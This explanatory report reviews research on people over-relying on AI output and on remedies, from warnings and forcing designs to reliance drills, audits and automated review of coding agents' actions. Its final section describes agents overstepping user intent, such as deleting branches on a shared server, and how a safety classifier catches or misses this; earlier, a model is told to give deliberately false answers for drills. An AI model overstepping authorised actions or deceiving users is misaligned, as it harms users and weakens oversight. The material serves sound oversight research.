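Suppose the manager accepts 95% of her assistant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The gap between these figures, 15 points, is a rough measure of how well she tells them apart. Two imaginary remedies could change her behaviour like this:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
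| After a remedy that makes her more suspicious | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| After a remedy that improves her judgement | 93% | 40% | 53 points |

Both remedies reduce over-reliance, so both would look successful in a study that measured only how people handle wrong answers. If a worker receives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and only becomes more suspicious, she stops two more errors but also rejects 18 more good answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes.

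### Why explanations persuade people

An explanation of an AI's answer helps people check it only if it makes mistakes easier to find. Otherwise, people may take the explanation as a sign that the AI knows what it is doing. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, published in 2023. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026).

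In the budget example, the manager could check "this licence is on line 14 of the contracts list" in seconds, and she would see that the contract ended in March. "This figure reflects historical spending patterns" sounds just as reasonable but gives her nothing to look up.

Romeo and Conti concluded from their review that explanations often make a system more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations and very simple ones can both reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A 2024 meta-analysis, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

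Misleading explanations can also reduce accuracy more than correct ones improve it. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

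Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the reasons. They had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, then see an AI's recommendation and decide again. They designed the AI to be right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had led to the recommendation.

People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one more often. After the researchers controlled for these beliefs, perceived transparency was associated with doing this less often, so it may have helped some people examine the recommendation. The harmful association through the two beliefs was larger (0.43 against −0.26 in the statistical model), leaving a net association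 of 0.17. Perceived transparency had the same association, 0.17, with switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. People who found the AI more transparent therefore followed it more whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling when to follow it.

The finding about responsibility resembles Wiles's explanation for why some managers reviewed an "AI employee's" work less well. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not what people believed about the AI. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of 0.1 with harmful switches, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The study is better evidence about who over-relies on AI than about the effects of explanations.

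### Showing the source instead

Designers can also show people the material behind an answer and let them judge it for themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with giving people an explanation. They showed 162 US adults 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked whether each was correct. About 30% were wrong. Participants could consult either the full article, three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked out, or an explanation by a language model.

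The researchers report how often each group accepted an answer and how often it judged correctly. With 30% of answers wrong, these two figures are enough to work out over-reliance:

Share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

The group with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of answers and judged 80.8% correctly, so it accepted about 60% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

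| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Gap | 65 points | 65 points | 38 points |
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Compared with the full article, the three paragraphs made people quicker and slightly more suspicious, but no better at telling correct from incorrect. People given the AI explanations were the fastest, but they missed more than twice as many errors as either other group. Average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, so the people given AI explanations had no sense that they were missing more errors.

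The gap shrinks when people accept nearly everything, so it may overstate the damage to their judgement. Under the standard statistical model for searches of rare targets, the three groups were about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers, which still leaves the employer with the extra errors.

The explanations were also more one-sided than participants knew. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Although the AI sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway, the results may not apply to explanations that give the case for and against an answer.

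The type of answer also mattered. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. A few paragraphs can be enough to confirm a location, but a reader needs the rest of the article to see what a summary has left out.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a similar contrast in earlier research, where explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

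Sources help only people who open them. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly used the supporting material, so their results describe people who did use it. In an office, however, the manager can ignore the link to the contracts list.

### Making people think first

Some designs make people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

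In one study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In some conditions, people immediately saw the recommendation together with an explanation. In others, called forcing conditions, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the recommendation.

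| | No AI | Shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking cut over-reliance by 16 points, but overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right about a meal, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its recommendation at once and 67% with forced thinking. Forced thinking lowered accuracy by about 5 points on good advice and raised it by 19 on bad advice, a small but real improvement in telling the two apart. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did far better than either group.

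The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the study gives no reason to think that answering first works better than a 30-second delay.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An employer who chooses software by how much staff enjoy using it could therefore end up with more errors.

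The people who benefited were also mainly those who enjoy demanding thinking. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, their rate of correct decisions when the advice was bad rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Forcing people to think has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. The recommendations biased their assessments, and none of the three designs meant to make them think reduced that bias. Again, the failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

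In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on tasks closer to office work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from the language model GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted mistakes. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both exercises and some did neither.

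The abstract says that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The group that answered them did have the lowest rate of overreliance, but it was significantly lower only than that of the "what if" group, which had the highest. Neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found less accurate feedback with the assumption questions than with no questions. The paper presents this as consistent with its simpler comparison, where the assumption group was the most accurate, so one of the two results may contain a mistake.

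Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though over-reliance was highest with them. People's opinion of a forcing design is a poor guide to whether it works.

If the manager wrote her own budget before opening the assistant's, she would lose all the time the assistant saves. It would be quicker to write down only what she expects for the five largest lines first. She would then notice a large discrepancy, but would probably miss one cancelled licence.

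### "I'm not sure, but"

A warning is most useful when it appears with the answers that are most likely to be wrong. For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and attach warnings to eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. A manager who checked those 17 answers could find eight errors. If the 17 warnings were placed at random, she would find fewer than two on average.

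The way an assistant words its uncertainty affects how much people rely on it. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a language model. When the model's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The rise in accuracy suggests that people became more selective as well as more suspicious, since rejecting right and wrong answers equally often would have raised accuracy only if most of the answers were wrong.

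Stating the AI's confidence as a percentage may help less. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' "shown at once" conditions, the AI also stated how confident it was whenever it was unsure. People did no better with this than with an explanation alone.

It is harder to get a language model to express doubt in the right places. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that training can push models towards sounding certain, because the people who rate their answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. Readers also take a plain statement as a confident one, so an assistant that states a wrong price without qualification will seem sure of it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the training to penalise unwarranted certainty, but this could also produce a model that hedges everything, in which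 case the manager couldn't use its doubts to decide which answers to check.

### Warnings that never change

Many chatbots display a permanent warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is the same under every answer, so it can't show people which answers to check. At best, it makes them check more in general.

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed a disease, which depended only on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, always those with the same mix of cells. The researchers counted how often people misclassified these ten:

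| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors on the ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None about accuracy | 29% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | None about errors | 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | None about errors | 35% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
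| | Same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning can roughly halve these errors. The third used the same general warning as the second, but the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Warned participants showed some sign of copying the AI's mistake less after it was switched off. The "80% correct" and "20% wrong" messages mean the same thing, and the difference between their results could be due to chance.

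In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed the most bad advice, even though they later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups. Not knowing the error rate therefore doesn't seem to have been the problem, which casts some doubt on the idea that showing reviewers the true rate will make them check more.

Warned and unwarned participants did about equally well on the samples that the AI got right. This could mean that the warning helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but it may only have made them trust the AI less overall. The task was so easy that somebody who ignored the AI completely would have got nearly every sample right, so general distrust would not have lowered their scores. Such distrust would waste much more time with a budget that takes a week to prepare.

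Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the familiar disclaimer in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

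The students rarely followed the AI even without the disclaimer, so it had little over-reliance to reduce. The researchers had also made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so a student who changed their mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The disclaimer did not change how often students in the trial took the AI's advice, but the trial couldn't have shown whether they became better at choosing which advice to take.

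Any effect a disclaimer has probably also fades as people get used to it, as seems to happen with permission prompts, but both of these studies lasted a single session and couldn't show this. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" stayed cautious throughout the AI-assisted phase, while uninformed students followed more bad advice as it went on. A message on its own screen at the start of a task may hold people's attention better than small print that is always visible.

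### Letting people see the system fail

Trainers can tell people that an AI makes mistakes, or let them experience some of those mistakes. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared the two approaches in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could.

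Participants who had seen the system fail later looked at more of the information they needed to verify its advice. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers recorded what people checked as well as what they accepted. But checking more did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Some may have looked at the right reading without realising what it meant. The experiment supports failure training as a way to increase checking, but it doesn't show whether the training helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice. With only 24 participants, it could have missed a moderate effect on errors.

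Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, but warn that a bad first impression can make people reluctant to use AI at all. A trainer who shows the manager ten terrible drafts may lead her to go back to writing her own budgets. A realistic mix of good and bad drafts would give her practice in telling them apart.

More conventional training courses have had mixed results in medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that doctors may benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI. But doctors who make better diagnoses with a good model may still miss its mistakes.

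NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that tested this more directly. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They then worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions that one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

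The course didn't stop bad advice from affecting these physicians. It may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial included none for comparison.

Training on failures also takes more work to maintain than a general course, because somebody has to collect realistic mistakes and replace them when the system changes.

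## Do second reviewers, planted errors and audits keep checking effective?

Explanations, warnings and training leave it to the individual to check. An employer can also change the checking process, for example by adding a second reviewer, planting known mistakes or auditing approved work. Researchers have tested second reviewers and accountability in experiments with automated systems, mostly on students. Audits are based on sampling theory. The case for naming owners, rotating reviewers and running drills with AI users so far rests mainly on argument.

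### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two people each catch 60% of errors and work independently, both miss 16% of them (40% × 40%), so together they catch 84%. Engineers use the same calculation to justify backup pumps and duplicate sensors.

The calculation is too optimistic for people, partly because some errors are harder to find than others. If reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each reviewer catches 60% overall. A pair catches 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, which averages 75%. In a document with 20 errors, the first reviewer finds 12 and the second adds only three for the same amount of work. Both reviewers will also miss the manager's cancelled licence if neither opens the contracts list.

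People may also try less hard when somebody else is checking too. In a second experiment with simulated flights, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in crews of two. Both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments, but the co-pilot also solved multiplication problems, to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, solo students and crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. Two independent observers should have cut the missed events by more than half, and an experiment of this size would very probably have detected that.

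Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Skitka also found that telling students they *must* verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they were no better at noticing unannounced events. An office policy that only tells staff to verify AI output may therefore achieve very little.

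Skitka counted mistakes but didn't record how thoroughly people checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of the participants' three tasks was to check an automatic controller's decisions against the raw readings, and a full check meant opening two readings. Some people worked alone. The others learned that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions, and that only their joint result would count.

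| | Decisions fully checked (of 144) |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| Each person with a partner | 85 (59%) |
| Both partners combined | 125 (87%) |
| Two independent people, each checking as much as someone alone | 137 (95%) |

People with a partner did a quarter fewer checks than people working alone, and the gap widened during the session. Partners' checks overlapped no more than chance would predict, so the pairs fell short because each person did less. A pair's combined total was still higher than one person's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

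*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments, which contained failures to find. Partners who expected feedback only on their team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. But when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

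This suggests that a second reviewer is worth having if each reviewer's own work is visible. Two signatures on a budget show who approved it, but not who found what. Adding more signatures could even make checking worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

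### Reading blind

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In blind double reading, the second doesn't know what the first decided, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. Jacqueline Dinnes and colleagues reviewed the research in 2001 and found that double reading detected a few more cancers per 10,000 women screened. Its effect on false alarms depended on how programmes handled disagreements.

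Blind reading prevents the second reader from going along with the first, but it may not prevent loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* gives two reasons to expect it. One partner's contribution is hard to evaluate, and each partner's contribution duplicates the other's.

An office can copy the method by giving the second reviewer a clean draft instead of one with the first reviewer's comments. It can then also estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. If each finds 15 errors and nine are on both lists, each has found 60% of the errors the other found. If that is their catch rate for all errors, the draft has about 25 (15 ÷ 0.6). Together they have found 21, so about four remain. If the reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors, however, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

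Blind second review takes another person's time, plus time to settle disagreements. It stops being blind as soon as the second reviewer asks the first whether there is anything to worry about.

Reviewers will probably report more problems if they don't also have to solve them. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI's error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, so a firm's choice of second reviewer may matter.

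### Planting mistakes on purpose

Giving reviewers individual feedback requires knowing which errors they missed, so airports plant test items. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener finds out immediately afterwards that it was a test. The airport can then calculate each screener's catch rate, and screeners get practice with targets they would otherwise hardly ever see.

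This kind of practice has experimental support. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures missed fewer rare targets if they regularly had short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback.

In an office, planted errors can also show roughly how many real errors get through. Software engineers call this error seeding. Before a review, someone adds 20 known mistakes to a batch of drafts and keeps a list of them. The reviewers catch 8 of the 20, or 40%, and also find 6 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then:

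Real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate for planted errors = 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15

About nine real errors are therefore still in the drafts. This estimate is rough because 20 planted errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 64%. That uncertainty alone would allow anywhere from 9 to 31 real errors in total, including those already found.

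The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. The planted errors might be misplaced decimal points when the assistant's usual mistake is using out-of-date contracts. If reviewers catch 40% of the decimal errors but only 20% of the contract errors, the six real errors they found are out of 30, and they have missed 24. Planting mistakes from the assistant's earlier drafts would be more realistic, but somebody found those mistakes, so they may still be easier to catch than the ones nobody has noticed.

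*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI at work, in which an organisation secretly makes the AI's output worse and watches whether the user notices. The organisation can edit answers by hand or instruct the model to make mistakes. When the researchers told GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer with a convincing explanation, it attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder. It typically gets that question right.

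Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. This is stricter than counting the wrong answers a person accepts, so a drill needs errors that the user could have avoided unaided. Where it is hard to judge whether the user could have done so, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity, because missing a glaring error is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

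Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic but also the most dangerous, because a planted error might reach a patient or a customer. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers time drills to avoid emergencies and that some doctors be allowed to suspend them. They would restrict drills in nuclear command to a separate training environment. After a drill, someone must make sure that no planted error has done damage. With the 20 errors above, this means finding the 12 that reviewers missed before anyone passes the drafts on.

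Staff may also become anxious about when the next planted error is coming, or so suspicious that they reject good answers. Some might switch to AI systems that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill and giving those who fail a simple warning at first. Someone who fails repeatedly might be sent on a course, and if failures are widespread, the employer might redesign the work or even remove the AI.

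Nobody tested the drills for this proposal. They most resemble phishing tests, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month trial of these tests with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Training people when they fell for a fake email made very little difference to how often they fell for later ones. Drills may be more useful for measuring over-reliance than for reducing it.

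Even for measurement, planted errors work better for teams than for individuals. To reliably detect a fall in someone's catch rate from 60% to 40%, an employer would need nearly 100 planted errors before the fall and as many after it. At one planted error a week, that would take almost four years for a single reviewer. A team of 20 would get through the same number in about ten weeks if each member received one a week.

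*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends planted errors, and suggests that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. But it warns that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data in performance evaluations. It also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors have an incentive to learn what these look like and tell their colleagues. The catch rate for planted errors would then rise while real errors still got through.

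### What a clean audit proves

In a random audit, an auditor picks outputs at random from work that reviewers have approved and looks for real errors by comparing each output with independent evidence, such as the contracts list. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which outputs the auditor will pick. Choosing suspicious-looking drafts would uncover more errors per hour, but it wouldn't show how common errors are overall.

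If an auditor finds nothing wrong in 300 outputs, the error rate could still be above zero. The chance of a clean result is:

Chance of finding no errors = (1 − error rate × auditor's catch rate)^(sample size)

If 1% of items contain errors, a perfect auditor has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none in a sample of 300. Finding no errors in such a sample therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, the same result gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2%.

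| Outputs audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate, perfect auditor | Highest plausible error rate, auditor who catches half | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 750 hours |

Showing that errors are very rare requires checking many outputs. If a firm approves 20,000 outputs a year and an audit of 300 finds no errors, the year's outputs could still contain 200. That may be acceptable for stationery orders but not for payroll.

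An overall result can also hide a higher error rate on one type of task. If 270 of the 300 outputs are sums and 30 are price forecasts, the audit shows only that the error rate for forecasts is probably below about 10%. The result goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model.

The manager described in the section on routine use counts every error she doesn't notice as a success. Auditing a random sample corrects this by showing her some of the errors she missed, though Vicente and Matute's results cast doubt on whether she would then check more.

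When auditors get bored or busy, they may start rereading drafts instead of comparing them with the contracts list. They will then find fewer errors, which makes the drafts look more accurate than they are. Planting a few errors in the auditor's sample would reveal the problem.

### What should people answer for?

Accountability reduced automation-bias errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described earlier. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Its 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

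Mosier and colleagues, however, found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision didn't help. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help.

These findings may differ because reminding people of their responsibility has less effect than making them expect to explain a decision to someone. The pilots don't fit this neatly, but perhaps they already felt accountable because they fly passengers for a living.

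It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that most accountability experiments are short and that the researcher was usually present as an authority figure. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in their scores and in how much they shared with an automated partner, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This is weak evidence that accountability can work without a supervisor in the room, and it doesn't show that the effect would last through months of reviewing budgets.

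What people have to explain also matters. In the section on missed errors, a check cost the manager €4 of her time but was worth only 50 cents to her, so she would need another €3.50 of incentive to do it. If an auditor looks at 5% of the lines she approves, and she faces consequences only for errors the auditor finds, skipping a check rarely hurts her. Skipping lets an extra error through 1% of the time, and the auditor sees one in 20 of those. The consequence of a found error would have to be as bad as losing €7,000 to make the check worthwhile for her.

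If she instead has to show that she opened the contracts list, the auditor can spot a skipped check on any sampled line, even if the line is correct. A consequence as bad for her as losing €70 would then be enough, so a slightly awkward conversation might suffice. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability works better when the audience cares about how people reached their decisions.

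With this approach, she may still open the list and close it again without reading it. She could be asked to write each contract's end date beside the figure, which would be harder to fake than a tick in a box. But, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs, she could do this without paying attention. Keeping the record also takes time she could spend checking.

### Owners, rotation and long streaks

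A firm that treats AI as an employee may find that nobody feels accountable for the AI's work. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, because people hold the AI responsible but only humans can face consequences. One manager they interviewed said, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". The researchers suggest two remedies, neither of which their experiment tested. The first is to assign each agent a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. The second is to set review standards that stop people from asking for another review instead of making an effort themselves.

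Naming an owner for an AI agent is not enough. If the agent produces 400 drafts a week, checking each for five minutes would take the owner about 33 hours, so the owner will have to decide which drafts to check and when to stop using the agent. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, which comes from having the information and initiative to control it. An owner with only formal authority approves whatever the agent produces and later takes the blame for its errors.

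The owner may also be a poor auditor. Someone who introduced an agent and gets credit for the hours it saves has a reason not to find fault with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends that the person overseeing an AI should not benefit when its output is approved. It also advises employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers on GitHub approved more of AI agents' code as the reviewers gained experience. They proposed rotating reviewers to keep any one reviewer from becoming too comfortable. They also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals, and a dashboard that shows reviewers their own approval rate alongside defects found later.

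These are suggestions, and rotation could make checking worse. A newcomer hasn't been misled by a record of apparent successes, but also knows less about what the work should look like. In the coding experiment from *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described beginners fixed far fewer hidden defects than advanced programmers. Moving people after a few months might preserve some suspicion but lose much of the expertise. An employer could test this by giving new and established reviewers work with the same planted errors.

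Whether a streak of approvals suggests poor checking depends on how good the work is. Experienced GitHub reviewers approved about 42% of requests, so a typical one would approve ten in a row by chance only about once in 5,000 tries. Five of the 400 reviewers approved everything, and it would be sensible to recheck their reviews. But if 98% of an assistant's drafts are fine, even a flawless reviewer has a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row. Flagging her would waste an auditor's time and teach her to reject something trivial occasionally, which would break the streak without improving the review.

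### Spending attention where mistakes are permanent

Most of these practices take time that reviewers don't have, so a firm has to choose what to review. It could focus on actions that people can't undo or that affect outsiders, such as making payments, deleting files and emailing customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends requiring explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. For related routine actions, it suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together.

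The potential gain is large. Consider an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 50 are irreversible, and a reviewer with ten hours to check them. About 2% of actions are wrong, so one irreversible mistake and 19 others occur each week. An irreversible mistake costs €5,000 and any other €50. The catch rates below are guesses:

| | Time spread evenly | Time spent only on irreversible actions |
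|---|---|---|
| Time per irreversible action | 36 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Irreversible mistakes caught | 10% | 60% |
| Other mistakes caught | 10% | None |
| Average loss avoided per week | €595 | €3,000 |

Concentrating the reviewer's time avoids about five times as much loss, even though she misses every minor mistake. The advantage would disappear if looking longer didn't raise her catch rate much, which could happen when she lacks the evidence she needs to check an action.

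The practice also depends on sorting actions correctly. The manager's budget is only a draft when the assistant produces it, and she can change any line, but after two signatures it becomes an official figure. West Midlands Police's claims about Maccabi supporters likewise began as background material and later reached MPs. A rule based on the type of action would have let both through, because nobody sent money or deleted anything.

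Staff also have a reason to label work as low-risk if high-risk work has to wait for approval. If managers respond by requiring approval for nearly everything, reviewers will again have only 36 seconds per action, unless software handles the routine approvals. A firm can look for mislabelled work by including low-risk work in its random audits. Finding a customer's refund there suggests a labelling problem, even if the refund was correct.

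## Should another machine do part of the checking?

People approve most routine requests from AI agents, often without much thought, so an employer might lose little by having software approve them instead. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In Anthropic's tests, the software blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But a machine that checks another machine may miss the same things, and users may stop checking the second machine too.

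### How automated approval works

Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions. Users can switch back to approving each action themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of an earlier version, explains how the software sorts actions:

| Action | What happens |
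|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | It goes ahead |
| Editing files in the project folder | It goes ahead, because the user can review the change later |
| Anything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks it |

The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt, then checks whatever it flagged more carefully. It mainly blocks actions that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed outside the user's own systems, unless the user has asked for them. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

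After the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier checks only whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, not whether the work is correct. If an agent saved the manager's budget in its project folder with the cancelled licence still included, the classifier wouldn't examine the file, so somebody would still have to check the budget against the contracts list to catch the error.

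### The case for software

By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Without automated review, these users' commands would often run with no review at all.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, make the same argument for a similar system in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automated reviewer refused seven actions, the agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases, and only three went to the user.

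Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people would stop one or two of the ten, and the classifier would stop about nine. In the earlier tests, the classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would add 40 false alarms. About one in five or six blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see dangerous ones often enough to stay alert, but the classifier would still let about one dangerous action through without human review.

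The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the earlier version missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A careful user would have an advantage in judging what she had permitted, because she knows what she meant.

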